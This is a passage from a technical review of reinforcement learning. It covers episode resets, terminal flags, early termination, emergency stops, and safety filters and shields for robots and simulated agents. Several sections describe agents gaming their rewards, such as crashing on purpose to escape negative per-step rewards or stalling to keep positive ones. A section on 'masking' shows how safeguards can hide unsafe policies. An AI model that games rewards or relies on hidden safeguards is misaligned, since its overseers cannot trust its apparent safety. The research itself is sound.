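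Simpler measures worked better. Returning only the arm to a fixed pose between tasks, which needs no person, raised success by 10 percentage points at this reset interval and by 25 points with a reset every 320 steps. Using the shorter interval for the first 600,000 steps and the longer one afterwards raised success from 14% to 40%. The scripted check for objects out of reach achieved 64%. These results are evidence against learning to reset the environment. But Wu and colleagues describe no early aborts in their learned reset, so they didn't test whether a pretrained robot could learn to stop before a push that would lose the object.

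## How resets change what the agent learns

A reset can bias an agent toward failure, as it did for Farrahi and Mahmood's hopping robot, which gained speed by diving forward. It can also make an agent avoid falls more strongly than its reward function requires. Both effects depend on the value the training software assigns to what follows a failure, and that choice is separate from whether to reset the environment.

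### What the terminal flag removes

Software that learns Q-values by bootstrapping computes a target for each recorded step and moves its estimate toward that target:

y = r + γ(1 − d) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The terminal flag d is 1 if the step ended the episode and 0 otherwise. When d is 1, the target is just r, so any reward the agent could have earned later counts as zero.

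*CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, makes explicit that setting the termination flag does not change the environment's state. A program can set the flag and let the robot continue, or reset the robot and leave the flag at 0. Ordinary episodic training sets the flag and resets the robot whenever it fails, so the two decisions are easy to mistake for one.

A future worth zero can be good or bad for the agent, depending on what it would otherwise have received. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99. Continuing forever gives a discounted return of 100, while crashing on this step gives a return of 1. The crash therefore reduces the return by 99, even though the reward function contains no penalty for crashing.

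Now suppose every step gives a reward of −1, a common way to encourage speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing forever is worth −100. A crash is still worth only the reward for one step, −1, so the agent gets a higher return by crashing than by continuing forever.

A reachable goal may not remove the problem. If the agent can reach a goal in 50 steps, and reaching it ends the episode, the return is −(1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99), or about −39.5. The agent does better by crashing at once unless the designer adds a crash penalty of more than 38.5. An untrained agent may need a larger penalty because it hasn't found the goal yet, so its estimated return for continuing can fall toward −100.

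In the puck task, the agent's long-run penalty for a puck on the floor a metre from the goal is about 100. If the episode ended when the puck fell, the penalty would be about 1, and knocking the puck off the table could become the best policy.

### Crashing as an escape in practice

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for programs that learn from demonstrations, reduces the problem to three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or step into the third and end the episode. It should stay in the version where every reward is 1 and leave in the version where every reward is −1. Many such programs learn the rewards but wrongly give terminal states a value of zero, so the sign of the learned rewards decides whether the agent tends to stay or leave. A biased program can get one version right because of its bias, so both versions are needed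 to detect it.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both biases in larger tasks. Its agents received reward for imitating a demonstrator. Agents whose reward was always positive failed every task and ran to the time limit, because finishing would have stopped the reward. Agents whose reward was always negative did well where completing the task was the only way to end the episode. In a task that could end in several ways, they finished sooner than agents with a neutral reward but succeeded less often.

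Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the bias, as *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) notes. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a four-legged robot to cross obstacles, adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and raises any negative total to zero, so ending an episode early can never increase the agent's return. The same change would be a mistake in a task that ends on success, because it would give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

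### The case for ending the attempt at once

Once the sign problem is dealt with, there is a good argument for terminating at the first violation. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) starts from a constrained task, in which the agent has to maximise its total reward while keeping a separate total cost at or below a limit C. Early termination turns this into an ordinary task, in which the agent goes to an end state as soon as the cost exceeds C, receives a termination reward rₑ and earns nothing more. Any standard learning algorithm can then train the agent on it.

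Their main proposition is that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy for the new task is also the best policy for the constrained one. The proof compares two kinds of policy. One that respects the limit earns the same in both tasks, because the termination never happens. One that breaks the limit earns its reward up to that moment plus rₑ. The best achievable return is therefore

max { best return within the limit, best reward before a violation + rₑ }

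and a low enough rₑ makes the first term larger.

For example, in a task with a reward of −1 per step, a safe route of 40 steps earns −40, while stepping into lava at step 5 earns −5 + rₑ. With rₑ = 0, the lava is the better choice, as in the escape above. Any rₑ below −35 makes the safe route better. The proposition guarantees that such a value exists, but the designer has to find it.

The result assumes deterministic physics, episodes of a fixed maximum length, and at least one policy that can stay within the limit. Under deterministic physics, a policy either always breaks the limit from a given start or never does, so even an enormous penalty affects only policies that break it. When outcomes are partly random, a constraint usually limits the average cost, but the termination penalty applies to every unlucky run. One of the test tasks allows the agent to hit a bomb once in ten games on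 average. A policy that hits one in a hundred games is well within that limit, but with rₑ = −1,000 it loses 10 points per game in expectation. To avoid that loss, the agent might give up reward that the original constraint allowed it to collect.

Early termination also saves exploration. If the forbidden states are ones the agent can't leave, Sun and colleagues show that an algorithm for the constrained task has a worst-case regret at least

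|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

times that of a suitable algorithm for the terminated task, where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of forbidden ones. In a maze of 256 squares with 100 squares of lava, the factor is 256/157, or about 1.6. The practical effect can be larger. On three simulated walking robots, the algorithms that Sun and colleagues tried learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, and none succeeded when it didn't.

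They also identify the main drawback, which they call limited state visitation. If each attempt begins in the same place and ends at the first violation, the agent sees little beyond the area around its start. In their lava maze, TD3, a standard algorithm, succeeded in 2 of 10 trials on both the easy and the hard version. They then added a recurrent network that summarises the agent's last few steps, to help the agent apply what it learned in one place to another. With this addition, it succeeded in 10 of 10 trials on the easy maze and 8 of 10 on the hard one, while two algorithms designed for constrained tasks succeeded in at most 4.

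They also tried ending the episode at the first violation in tasks that allow some cost. On a simulated car with an allowance of 50, this gave lower cost and higher reward than tracking the remaining allowance. They acknowledge that it can fail when a task can't be solved with so little cost.

### Emergency stops

It can be worth ending an episode before anything has gone wrong. In *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019) stop the agent whenever it enters a state that a competent expert would rarely visit. A supervisor can press a button to stop it, or software can work out the permitted states from recordings of the expert. The agent then receives no further reward for that episode. In their theory all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this is the heaviest possible penalty, and the agent can't use a stop to escape negative rewards.

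The stops make exploration faster but may rule out something useful. Let h(s) be the probability that the expert visits state s at some point in an episode of H steps. The best policy under the stops then falls short of the expert by at most

H × (the sum of h(s) over all forbidden states)

If H is 100 and the forbidden states have a combined h of 0.02, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. If the expert never visits those states, the bound is zero, and the agent can still outperform the expert by using the permitted states better.

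On a slippery grid with holes, Ainsworth and colleagues forbade the half of the states that an optimal policy was least likely to visit. The agent learned much faster, and the final result was only slightly worse. In a pendulum-balancing task, an agent without stops first spun the pendulum as fast as it could. With limits on speed, it soon gave up spinning and learned to balance. A simulated cheetah without stops often learned to scoot on its back, and adding stops made it more likely to learn to run.

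These speedups don't count the work of obtaining the expert. For the pendulum and the cheetah, the limits came from the best of a set of policies first trained without any stops. The method makes more sense where recordings already exist. On the grid, 10 recorded attempts were enough to set very good stops. A policy trained with stops can continue training without them, which would recover some of what the stops had ruled out.

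Stops can also mislead an agent when they provide little information about the task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tunes existing policies so that they trigger fewer stops. In one test, a simulated lunar lander triggered a stop if it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground. When the objective also favoured staying close to the original policy, the agent learned to land.

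### Warnings before contact

A collision flag gives an agent no reason to keep its distance, because the flag is 0 for both a near miss and a wide detour. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal without hitting two pillars, whose thickness it couldn't observe. With only a collision penalty, the arm passed within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars. When Hao increased their radius from 3 to 5.5 centimetres, the arm reached the goal without a collision in under 10% of attempts. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. Adding a second penalty, which began eight centimetres from a pillar and grew as the arm got closer, kept the arm 47.9 millimetres away. The arm then succeeded in more than 88% of attempts at every radius tested,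 on paths about 19% longer.

*CaT* instead assigns each step a termination probability δ that increases with the size of the violation, and multiplies both the reward and the later value by 1 − δ. At δ = 0.1, an action followed by a return of 50 loses about 5. A robot that slightly exceeds a joint torque limit therefore gets a signal to correct it without losing all its future reward. As with full termination, this works as a penalty only if the expected future return is positive. *SoloParkour* uses the same scheme, which is why its positive rewards matter.

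Some methods make the opposite error and ignore the lost future. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains an agent to reach many goals by learning which future states tend to follow each action. If half of all trips along a ledge end in a fall, the recorded futures come from the other half, so the ledge can look as good as a safe path. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) shows that termination leads such methods to systematically overestimate value. Its correction weights each action by how much of the future remains after terminations, which improved survival and goal-reaching in simulated navigation and walking tasks. The only safety information it needs is whether each episode ended in failure.

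### Resets that leave the target alone

A reset can also help an agent learn without penalizing failure. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026), the agent returns to its start with a fixed probability at every step, whatever state it is in. The software doesn't record this jump as a transition or use it to update values, so the resets change only which states the agent visits. If the software recorded the jump as an ordinary step, the agent would learn values for an environment that sometimes returns it to its start.

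On an open 120-by-120 grid with the goal 40 steps from the start, moderate reset rates made learning faster. Some of the gain came from cutting off long walks away from the goal, so the agent reached it more often. But the same resets sped up learning more than they sped up a random walker's search. Agents that reached the goal between resets had taken shorter paths, and information about the reward spread back along those paths to the start in fewer episodes.

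A second grid had a cliff and occasional gusts of wind, so how close to the edge the agent should walk depended on the designer's choices. With a discount factor of 0.5, the optimal path was a long detour; with 0.99, it was a short path near the cliff. Changing the reset rate affected how fast the agent learned but not the path it ended up with. A fall carried a penalty of 100 and returned the agent to the start, and the software kept counting the reward it could earn from there. The total penalty for a fall was therefore the stated 100 plus the effect of the extra delay.

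These resets helped in fewer conditions when a neural network had to learn the values. The task was to drive a weak car out of a valley by building up momentum. Resets helped when the valley had a deep trap and the only reward was at the goal. They didn't help in an ordinary valley, or when the car received −1 at every step, which gave it a learning signal from the start. Very frequent resets did harm because the car never had time to build up speed.

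### Starting from many places

Instead of returning the agent to one starting place, a simulator can start attempts anywhere. This is a direct answer to limited state visitation, and Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to robot arms that insert pegs, screw in table legs and fit drawers. Their system, OmniReset, prepares four kinds of starting state and draws from them at random:

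- The object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is anywhere in the workspace.
- The object lies on the table and the gripper is close to one of 1,000 precomputed grasps.
- The gripper already holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, for instance with a peg halfway into its hole, and the gripper is next to it.

OmniReset gives the robot no instructions for getting from one kind of state to another. The robot first learns to finish the task from states near the goal, and the value of those states then makes earlier ones worth reaching. Given exact object positions, the trained policies solved the three tasks in 90% to 95% of simulated attempts that started from the first kind of state. Methods that learned from 100 demonstrations did far worse on the harder versions of the tasks. Their success rates also fell sharply when a force disturbed the starting position,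 while those of OmniReset's policies barely changed.

Yin and colleagues then trained camera-based policies to imitate these and ran them on a real arm without further training.

| Task | Exact positions, simulation | Camera, simulation | Camera, real arm | Real arm, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% | 22% |
| Screwing in a leg | 94% | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| Inserting a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% | 6% |

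Most of the peg successes came after the robot had dropped the peg or changed its grip, so it had learned to recover as well as to insert. Practice from awkward positions is a plausible reason, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. The drawer result shows how poorly success in simulation can carry over. The approach also depends on resets that take almost no effort. On a real robot, someone would have to put the object into the gripper in mid-air thousands of times. Even in simulation, the method needed many parallel copies to learn a whole task.

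### The hidden collision penalty

The argument for termination is weakest when the agent will recover and carry on. *ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) studies a one-tenth-scale car that learns to race around a track lined with soft hoses. When the car hits the side, a fixed, hand-designed controller (a programmed reset policy) backs it away, and learning resumes within seconds. The reward is the car's speed minus a collision penalty that increases with speed. If the software flags each collision as terminal, it adds a second penalty that is not in the reward function.

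To see its size, let τ_c be the number of steps up to and including the collision, τ_r the number of recovery steps, and G the return from the moment the car can drive again. Recovery earns no reward. The actual return is then

reward up to the collision + γ^(τ_c + τ_r) × G

The terminal target includes only the reward up to the collision. It omits γ^(τ_c + τ_r) × G, which is the hidden collision penalty.

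A fair target should still charge for the time spent recovering. Honda and colleagues take a car that recovers instantly as the standard of comparison, since such a car would pay only the stated penalty. Relative to that standard, the two targets lose

terminal: γ^τ_c × G

ReBound: (1 − γ^τ_r) × γ^τ_c × G

For example, if γ = 0.99, the agent collides on the next step, recovery takes 20 steps and the later return is 50, then the terminal target loses 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. ReBound's target loses (1 − 0.99²⁰) × 49.5 = 9.0. The hidden penalty is the difference, 40.5.

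| Recovery steps | Lost by terminal target | Lost by ReBound's target | Hidden penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.5 | 2.4 | 47.1 |
| 20 | 49.5 | 9.0 | 40.5 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 31.4 | 18.1 |

The hidden penalty is largest when recovery is quickest, which is when a collision matters least. It also grows as the policy improves, because a better driver loses a larger return G.

ReBound removes this penalty by treating the collision and the recovery as one long step. If the whole step lasts L ticks of the clock, the target is

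y = r + γ^L max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the state in which the car starts driving again. In ordinary driving L is 1, and this is the usual target with no terminal flag. A simpler alternative, the time-out target, also keeps the later value but always sets L to 1, so recovery appears to take no time.

Without terminations, the average reward adds a large constant to the Q-values, which can make learning unstable. ReBound therefore also uses reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward.

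On one simulated track, the hidden penalty appears to have been much larger than the stated one, which comes to 3 at the top speed of 3 metres per second. Recovery took 38 steps on average, and the return far from any collision was about 26. If the return after recovery was similar, the hidden penalty was about 18.

### What the cars learned

In the main simulated tests, each driving attempt lasted up to 500 steps or until the first collision. The table gives each method's average return and the share of its attempts that ended in a collision.

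| Track | Controller without learning | Terminal target | Time-out target | ReBound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack-Sim | 7.6 (0%) | 52.9 (70%) | 11.1 (100%) | 139.7 (3%) |
| MoscowRaceway | 64.9 (100%) | 136.3 (87%) | 84.5 (100%) | 234.8 (30%) |
| Oschersleben | 144.4 (83%) | 161.9 (73%) | 52.7 (100%) | 220.7 (33%) |

ReBound penalizes a collision less than the terminal target does, yet its cars collided far less often. Honda and colleagues attribute this to how easily a network can learn each target. The terminal target drops almost to zero just before a collision, and the network smoothed over that drop, so its estimates were worst where accuracy mattered most. ReBound's target dips by only about a third, and the network followed it more closely. The penalty can also be too small, as it was for the time-out cars, which drove too aggressively and crashed in every test.

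Without reward centering, ReBound's corrected target gave returns of 47.4, 130.6 and 83.9 on the three tracks, all lower than with the terminal target. Adding centering to the terminal target also lowered returns. The improvement therefore came from combining the two changes, and it doesn't show that removing the hidden penalty helps in general. When soft actor-critic replaced the original learning algorithm, ReBound raised the return on two tracks but lowered it on Oschersleben from 256.5 to 186.8.

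The network also learned imperfectly how much to penalize long recoveries. In a separate test, Honda and colleagues varied the recovery time in the recorded data. With a recovery of 640 steps, the correct target keeps less than 0.2% of the later value, but the network kept 31%. A car with this error would greatly underestimate how much a very long recovery reduces later value.

On the real car, they trained each learning method once on a 13-metre loop and tested it from 10 starting positions.

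| Method | Return, driving on after collisions | Return, ending at first collision |
|---|---|---|
| Controller without learning | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Terminal target | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| ReBound | 68.3 | 73.3 |

ReBound's car averaged 2.0 metres per second in both tests, against 1.2 to 1.4 for the terminal target. The gap is large, but each method was trained only once, so it is unclear how much of the gap was luck. ReBound's returns also varied widely, with standard deviations of 56 and 61. After further training on a new 40-metre course, the car covered an average of 20.5 metres per attempt, about half a lap. The method also assumes that the car can recover from every collision and that no collision damages the car or the track.

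### A second collision before the reset

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, keep the terminal target and change only when the environment resets. Their simulated robots cross cluttered rooms using a laser scanner. Normally, a collision moves the robot to a new random start with a new goal, away from the narrow gap it has just failed to pass. Under a collision budget of K, the robot stays where it is and tries again, and the scene resets only after K collisions, on success, or when time runs out.

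The software flags every collision as terminal, so rewards the robot receives afterward don't offset the penalty. It also discards the first collision-free step after each collision. Otherwise, the robot would learn a value for driving on from a position against the wall, which can't happen in the tests, where any collision counts as failure.

With a budget of two, the final success rate rose from 0.93 to 0.96 in the training environment and from 0.74 to 0.80 in an unseen one. These figures average 10 training runs, each tested on the same 50 tasks, so the gains amount to 15 and 30 extra successes in 500 attempts. The effect on speed was clearer, as the robots reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% with at least 36.7% fewer training steps.

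Larger budgets were less useful, and with K = 50 the robots did worse than with an immediate reset throughout training. A robot stuck against an obstacle produces many nearly identical collisions, which crowd out more informative experience. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem with a filter that drops a collision if the robot's heading has changed by less than a set angle. With the angle set to three degrees and K = 50, the filter discarded 94% of 5,587 collisions. Filtering also made the final success rate depend much less on K.

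Robots trained with the budget of two also completed courses in real offices where robots trained with immediate resets collided or got stuck. However, Wang and colleagues report these trials only as examples, without success rates.

### When the two cases conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the reset and the terminal flag are separate choices.

| | The scene returns to a start | The scene carries on |
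|---|---|---|
| Later value removed | Early termination by Sun and colleagues, emergency stops by Ainsworth and colleagues | Collision budget by Wang and colleagues |
| Later value kept | Stochastic resetting by Zhou and colleagues | ReBound by Honda and colleagues |

The columns concern where the agent gets its next experience. Resetting at once helps if the agent would otherwise waste time, as the cheetah does at the bottom of its cliff, and continuing helps if the agent can learn something from a second try. A designer can test which works better, though the answer may change during training. The collision budget and early termination therefore penalize a collision in the same way, by removing the value of what would have come after it.

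The rows conflict because they can make different policies optimal. Suppose a fast line through a corner adds 1 to the return but sometimes ends in a collision, and ignore the stated penalty. With the numbers used above, a collision reduces the return by 49.5 under the terminal target and by 9.0 under ReBound's. The fast line is then better under the terminal target only if the chance of a collision is below about 2%, but under ReBound's it is better up to about 11%. At 5%, it is better only under ReBound's target.

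Which line is better depends on how the car will be used. If the car will back away from the wall and drive on, as it does in training, the fast line earns more reward over time. If the first collision ends the race, the slow line is better. A designer who wants a policy that never collides has set a constraint, so the proposition of Sun and colleagues applies, subject to its assumptions. ReBound did better in the simulated races even under the stricter rule, but that result reflects how well the networks learned, and the two objectives still differ.

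Neither target accounts for the damage itself. If a robot breaks a glass and can continue after 20 steps, ReBound's target subtracts 9.0 for the lost time and nothing for the glass. For the same broken glass, the terminal target subtracts 49.5 for a skilled robot with a later return of 50, but only about 5 for a beginner with a later return of 5. A designer who cares about the glass has to add a penalty for breaking it to the reward.

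*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested explicit penalties of this kind, treating each reset as an extra step that carries a penalty. Higher penalties generally led agents to learn policies that needed fewer resets. The study also let agents choose when to reset. Many of these agents ended with about the same reward per step as agents with predefined resets, and a few did better, including simulated cheetahs and four-legged robots trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm. Some learning curves were still rising when training stopped, so the comparison may understate what agents can learn when they control their own resets.

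## When safe training does not show a safe agent

A training run can have few accidents because the policy is careful, or because something outside the policy caught its mistakes. Masking occurs when an outside safeguard makes training look safe although the policy alone would not be. Its size is the difference between two measurements:

masking gap = harm without the safeguard − harm with the safeguard

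Both terms of the gap measure harm by the same policy, with learning switched off, over the same number of steps from the same starting states. Harm can be any count the designer cares about, such as falls or broken glasses. A gap of zero does not show that a policy is safe, because a policy that breaks a glass on every attempt, with or without the safeguard, also has a gap of zero.

### Two arms with the same record

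Suppose a sensor on the puck table triggers a hard reset as soon as the puck comes within two centimetres of the edge. If that never happens, the reset comes after 100 steps. One arm nudges the puck down the middle of the table. Another drives it hard at the edge on every attempt, and the sensor stops it each time. Here are invented results for 1,000 attempts:

| | Careful arm | Reckless arm |
|---|---|---|
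| Hard resets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Falls with the sensor on | 0 | 0 |
| Resets triggered by the sensor | 0 | 1,000 |
| Falls in 1,000 attempts with the sensor off | 0 | 1,000 |
| Masking gap, in falls per attempt | 0 | 1 |

The two arms have the same number of resets and the same number of falls. They differ only in the reason for each reset, which a log that just counts resets doesn't record.

A log of reasons is worth having, because it limits how unsafe the policy can be. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, prove that

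P(failure without the safeguard) ≤ P(failure with it) + P(the policy triggers it)

Runs with and without the safeguard are identical until it first steps in. A failure without the safeguard either comes before that moment, and so happens in both runs, or comes after an action the safeguard would have blocked.

For the reckless arm, the right-hand side is 0 + 1, so its clean record gives no information about what happens without the sensor. For the careful arm, neither event occurred in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent and the policy didn't change between them, the true rate is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence, by a standard rule of thumb. This bound applies only to attempts from the same starting states.

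Leave no Trace can produce an arm that has a good safety record in training but still proposes dangerous pushes, because the forward policy's reward has no term for early aborts. The forward policy can learn from pucks that fell before the aborts became reliable, but when an abort blocks a push, the policy gets no data on what the push would have done. In the earlier example with three networks, the forward policy was still proposing the hard outward push after the abort rule had learned to block it.

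A low count of hard resets in that method therefore results from the forward policy, the reset policy and the abort rule working together. The count is relevant if a lab later uses all three. If the lab installs only the forward policy, because the job is just to push pucks to a goal, it removes what kept the puck on the table. The number of aborts is an imperfect measure of the danger, since an abort can also stop a harmless push that the reset policy hasn't yet learned to undo.

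### From a clean record to a safe policy

The case against inferring safety from a training record rests on three premises:

1. A training record describes the agent and its safeguards together.
2. A hard reset cuts off the aftermath of a failure.
3. Frequent hard resets keep the agent near its starting states.

If all three conditions hold, a clean training record is weak evidence that a policy will be safe when it runs without resets or starts from unfamiliar places. This doesn't mean the policy is unsafe, because the careful arm had an equally clean record.

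The training record describes the agent and its safeguard together, but this matters only if the agent is later used without the safeguard. Sharma and colleagues separate two ways of judging an agent that learns with few resets. In their deployment setting, the agent is trained first and then tested from its normal starting states. In their continuing setting, the agent learns on the job, like a robot that keeps a home clean, and its score is the reward it collects along the way. They give the example of sorting trash in a facility, where people could easily arrange interventions during use. If the same interventions continue on the job, the training record describes the agent and safeguard as they will be used.

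If the agent will keep acting after a failure, what it does next matters. Suppose the puck falls at step 30 and the environment resets at step 31. The record shows the fall, but not whether the arm would have stayed still or swept a lamp off the table while reaching for the puck. Early termination excludes this behavior by design. Little is lost if the owner will switch the robot off after the puck first falls anyway.

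Frequent resets limit the range of states an agent visits when the initial state distribution is narrow. Sharma and colleagues mapped where agents spent their time with frequent and with rare resets. In the mug task, the rarely reset agent's gripper drifted into the corners of the table, which the frequently reset agent seldom visited. A designer can widen the range by resetting to many different places, as OmniReset does.

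### Starting from unfamiliar places

Sharma and colleagues tested this effect by starting three policies trained on the mug task from positions spread uniformly over the possible states, instead of the usual starting positions. The policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance. The two policies trained with rare resets lost 14.3% (forward-backward RL) and 2% (VaPRL).

If these are proportions of the scores from the usual starting positions, the score fell from 0.80 to about 0.50 for the policy trained with frequent resets, from 0.94 to 0.81 for forward-backward RL, and from 0.98 to 0.96 for VaPRL. The policy with the most outside help in training was already the weakest, and starting from unfamiliar positions widened the gap.

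The test measures robustness rather than harm. The score depends only on whether the mug reached its goal, and nothing in the task can break. A policy that knocked over everything else on the way to the goal would still get full marks, while one that froze in an unfamiliar position would score zero even though it did no damage.

This comparison also covers only one of the six EARL tasks, and the methods differed in more than how often they reset. Forward-backward RL and VaPRL both encouraged the agent to practise from varied positions. On the peg task, where only frequent resets worked, a lab could not get a more robust policy just by resetting less.

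### Switching a safety filter off

A masking gap is easier to measure for a safety filter than for a reset, because an experimenter can switch the filter off without changing anything else. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation, some with filters and some without, then tested every agent with a filter on and with it off.

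In the main task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. A faster arrival counts as a crash. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens as the craft approaches:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205 × distance

The speed limit is about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and 0.24 at 20 metres. The version of the filter in the table below, called implicit simplex, simulates each proposed action followed by a simple backup controller taking over. If the backup controller could not then keep the craft within its limits, the filter switches to the backup controller immediately.

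The table gives results for PPO, each averaged over 10 agents. "2D" is the task restricted to a plane, and "3D" is the full task. Success is the share of attempts that ended in docking, and violations are the average number per attempt with the filter off.

| Training | 2D success, filter on | 2D success, filter off | 2D violations | 3D success, filter on | 3D success, filter off | 3D violations |
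|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 149 |
| No filter, penalty for speeding | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Filter, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.2 |

In the 2D task, agents trained with the filter and no penalty docked in 92% of attempts with the filter on and 34% with it off. Speed violations are a better measure of harm than the docking rate. With the filter off, these agents were speeding for most of each attempt, with about 148 violations in an average of 176 steps. With it on, their average return was 2.0, which an attempt with much speeding could not reach because the tests subtracted at least 0.1 for every step over the limit.

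Success can also stay high without the filter even though the policy is unsafe. Another version of the filter, explicit simplex, checks the craft against a safe region that its designers worked out in advance. Agents trained with it in the 2D task, again without a penalty, docked in 85% of attempts with the filter on and 83% with it off. With the filter off, they committed about 155 violations per 230-step attempt. Their average return with the filter on was −22.5, which suggests that this version often failed to enforce the speed limit even when it was active.

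### Did the filter cause the problem or conceal it?

Hamilton and colleagues call agents dependent on the filter if their performance drops without it, and they write that this can happen only to agents trained with one. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the 2D agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also did worse without the filter. These agents docked in 73% of attempts when tested with it and 27% when tested without it. They also committed nearly as many violations as the agents trained with a filter, 144 against 148.

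In this task, the filter seems mostly to have concealed a fault caused by the reward. The unpenalised reward did not discourage speeding on the way in, and both groups sped. Success fell by 58 percentage points for the filtered agents and 47 for the unfiltered ones, but luck could explain the 11-point difference. Hamilton and colleagues trained four groups of 2D agents with neither filter nor penalty, and the groups' success rates ranged from 20% to 47%. The comparison of the same agents with the filter on and off doesn't have this weakness.

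In a simpler task, removing the filter after training caused no drop in performance. The agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright, and the filter intervened if the pendulum was about to tip further. PPO agents trained with the filter and no penalty kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps in every test, with or without the filter. By the end of training, the filter never had to intervene. This is probably because the reward is highest when the pendulum is upright, so the agents learned the safe behaviour from the task's reward.

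Agents became severely dependent on the filter in the same task when Hamilton and colleagues changed what the software recorded. In one arrangement, whenever the filter replaced an action, the training data listed the replacement as if the agent had chosen it. PPO agents trained this way kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the filter on, but it was still correcting them about 28 times per attempt. With the filter off, they kept the pendulum up for only 65 steps on average.

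Whether an agent became dependent also varied with the random seed, so testing one agent doesn't show that another trained the same way is safe.

Experiments with shields give stronger evidence that a filter can make the policy itself worse. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of the game Snake. Their shield looks a few steps ahead and blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one.

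Shielding improved performance during learning in every case. But in most of the experiments, the shielded agents ended up with less safe policies than agents trained without a shield. An unshielded agent learns to avoid a dangerous move by making it and getting a negative reward. A shielded agent never makes the move, so it may value that move as highly as a safe one. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs it after training.

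A good score doesn't show that an unshielded agent is safe either, so its violations have to be counted separately. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the unshielded agent on the slippery cliff reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The study compares learning with and without a shield, but doesn't include agents whose shield is removed after training.

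### What a reset leaves visible

These results only partly apply to hard resets. A filter prevents the violation, so the agent has no violation to learn from. With an ordinary hard reset, the puck does fall, the agent gets whatever reward follows, and the log can record the fall.

Resets therefore do not hide the chance of a first fall in an attempt, provided that someone records falls and the agent will start from the same places in use. If a policy drops the puck in 10 of 1,000 training attempts, it will also drop it in about 1% of attempts when nobody is there to reset the table. The record leaves out any harm after the fall. The arm may do nothing more, or it may damage something at every later step.

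Suppose an arm searching for a dropped puck has a 2% chance per step of breaking a glass, and there are plenty of glasses. The expected damage per drop is 0.02 glasses if the reset comes after one step, and 20 if it comes after 1,000. The expected harm differs by a factor of 1,000, even though the arm is equally likely to drop the puck in both cases.

Some hard resets work more like filters. In the two-arm example, the edge sensor ends the attempt before the puck falls, as does a supervisor who presses a stop button early. Whether such a reset makes the final policy more or less cautious depends on the learning target, and the shielding experiments don't show which effect is more common.

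### Penalising the agent for needing help

Penalizing the agent each time the safeguard steps in appears to work very well in the 3D docking task but not in the 2D task. In 3D, agents trained with the filter and this penalty docked in 89% of attempts with the filter on and 92% with it off, with about one violation per attempt. In 2D, with the same kind of filter and the same penalty, success still fell from 73% to 46% when the filter was turned off, and violations stayed at 148.

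The size of the penalty may explain much of the 2D result. Agents lost 0.001 for each step on which the filter intervened and earned 1 for docking. The 2D agents triggered about 108 interventions per attempt, so they lost only about 0.11 in total. Agents trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding lost at least 0.1 per violation, 100 times as much, and they learned to keep to the limit in both tasks. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

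The 3D agents may also have learned from the larger penalty. Those trained with the filter and no penalty had an average return of −33 in tests with the filter on, which is possible only if they often broke the speed limit despite the filter. The agents trained with a penalty for interventions probably did the same early in training, and Hamilton and colleagues list the speeding penalty among those applied to such agents. If so, the 3D agents learned to slow down because their filter let some speeding through, while the 2D agents had almost no reason to slow down because their filter was effective. Hamilton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

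Könighofer and colleagues also tried "informed" shields, which gave the agent a negative reward for every blocked action. In most experiments, the final policies were still less safe than those of unshielded agents. A penalty can help, but including one doesn't show that the agent has learned to act safely without the shield.

### A guarantee and its conditions

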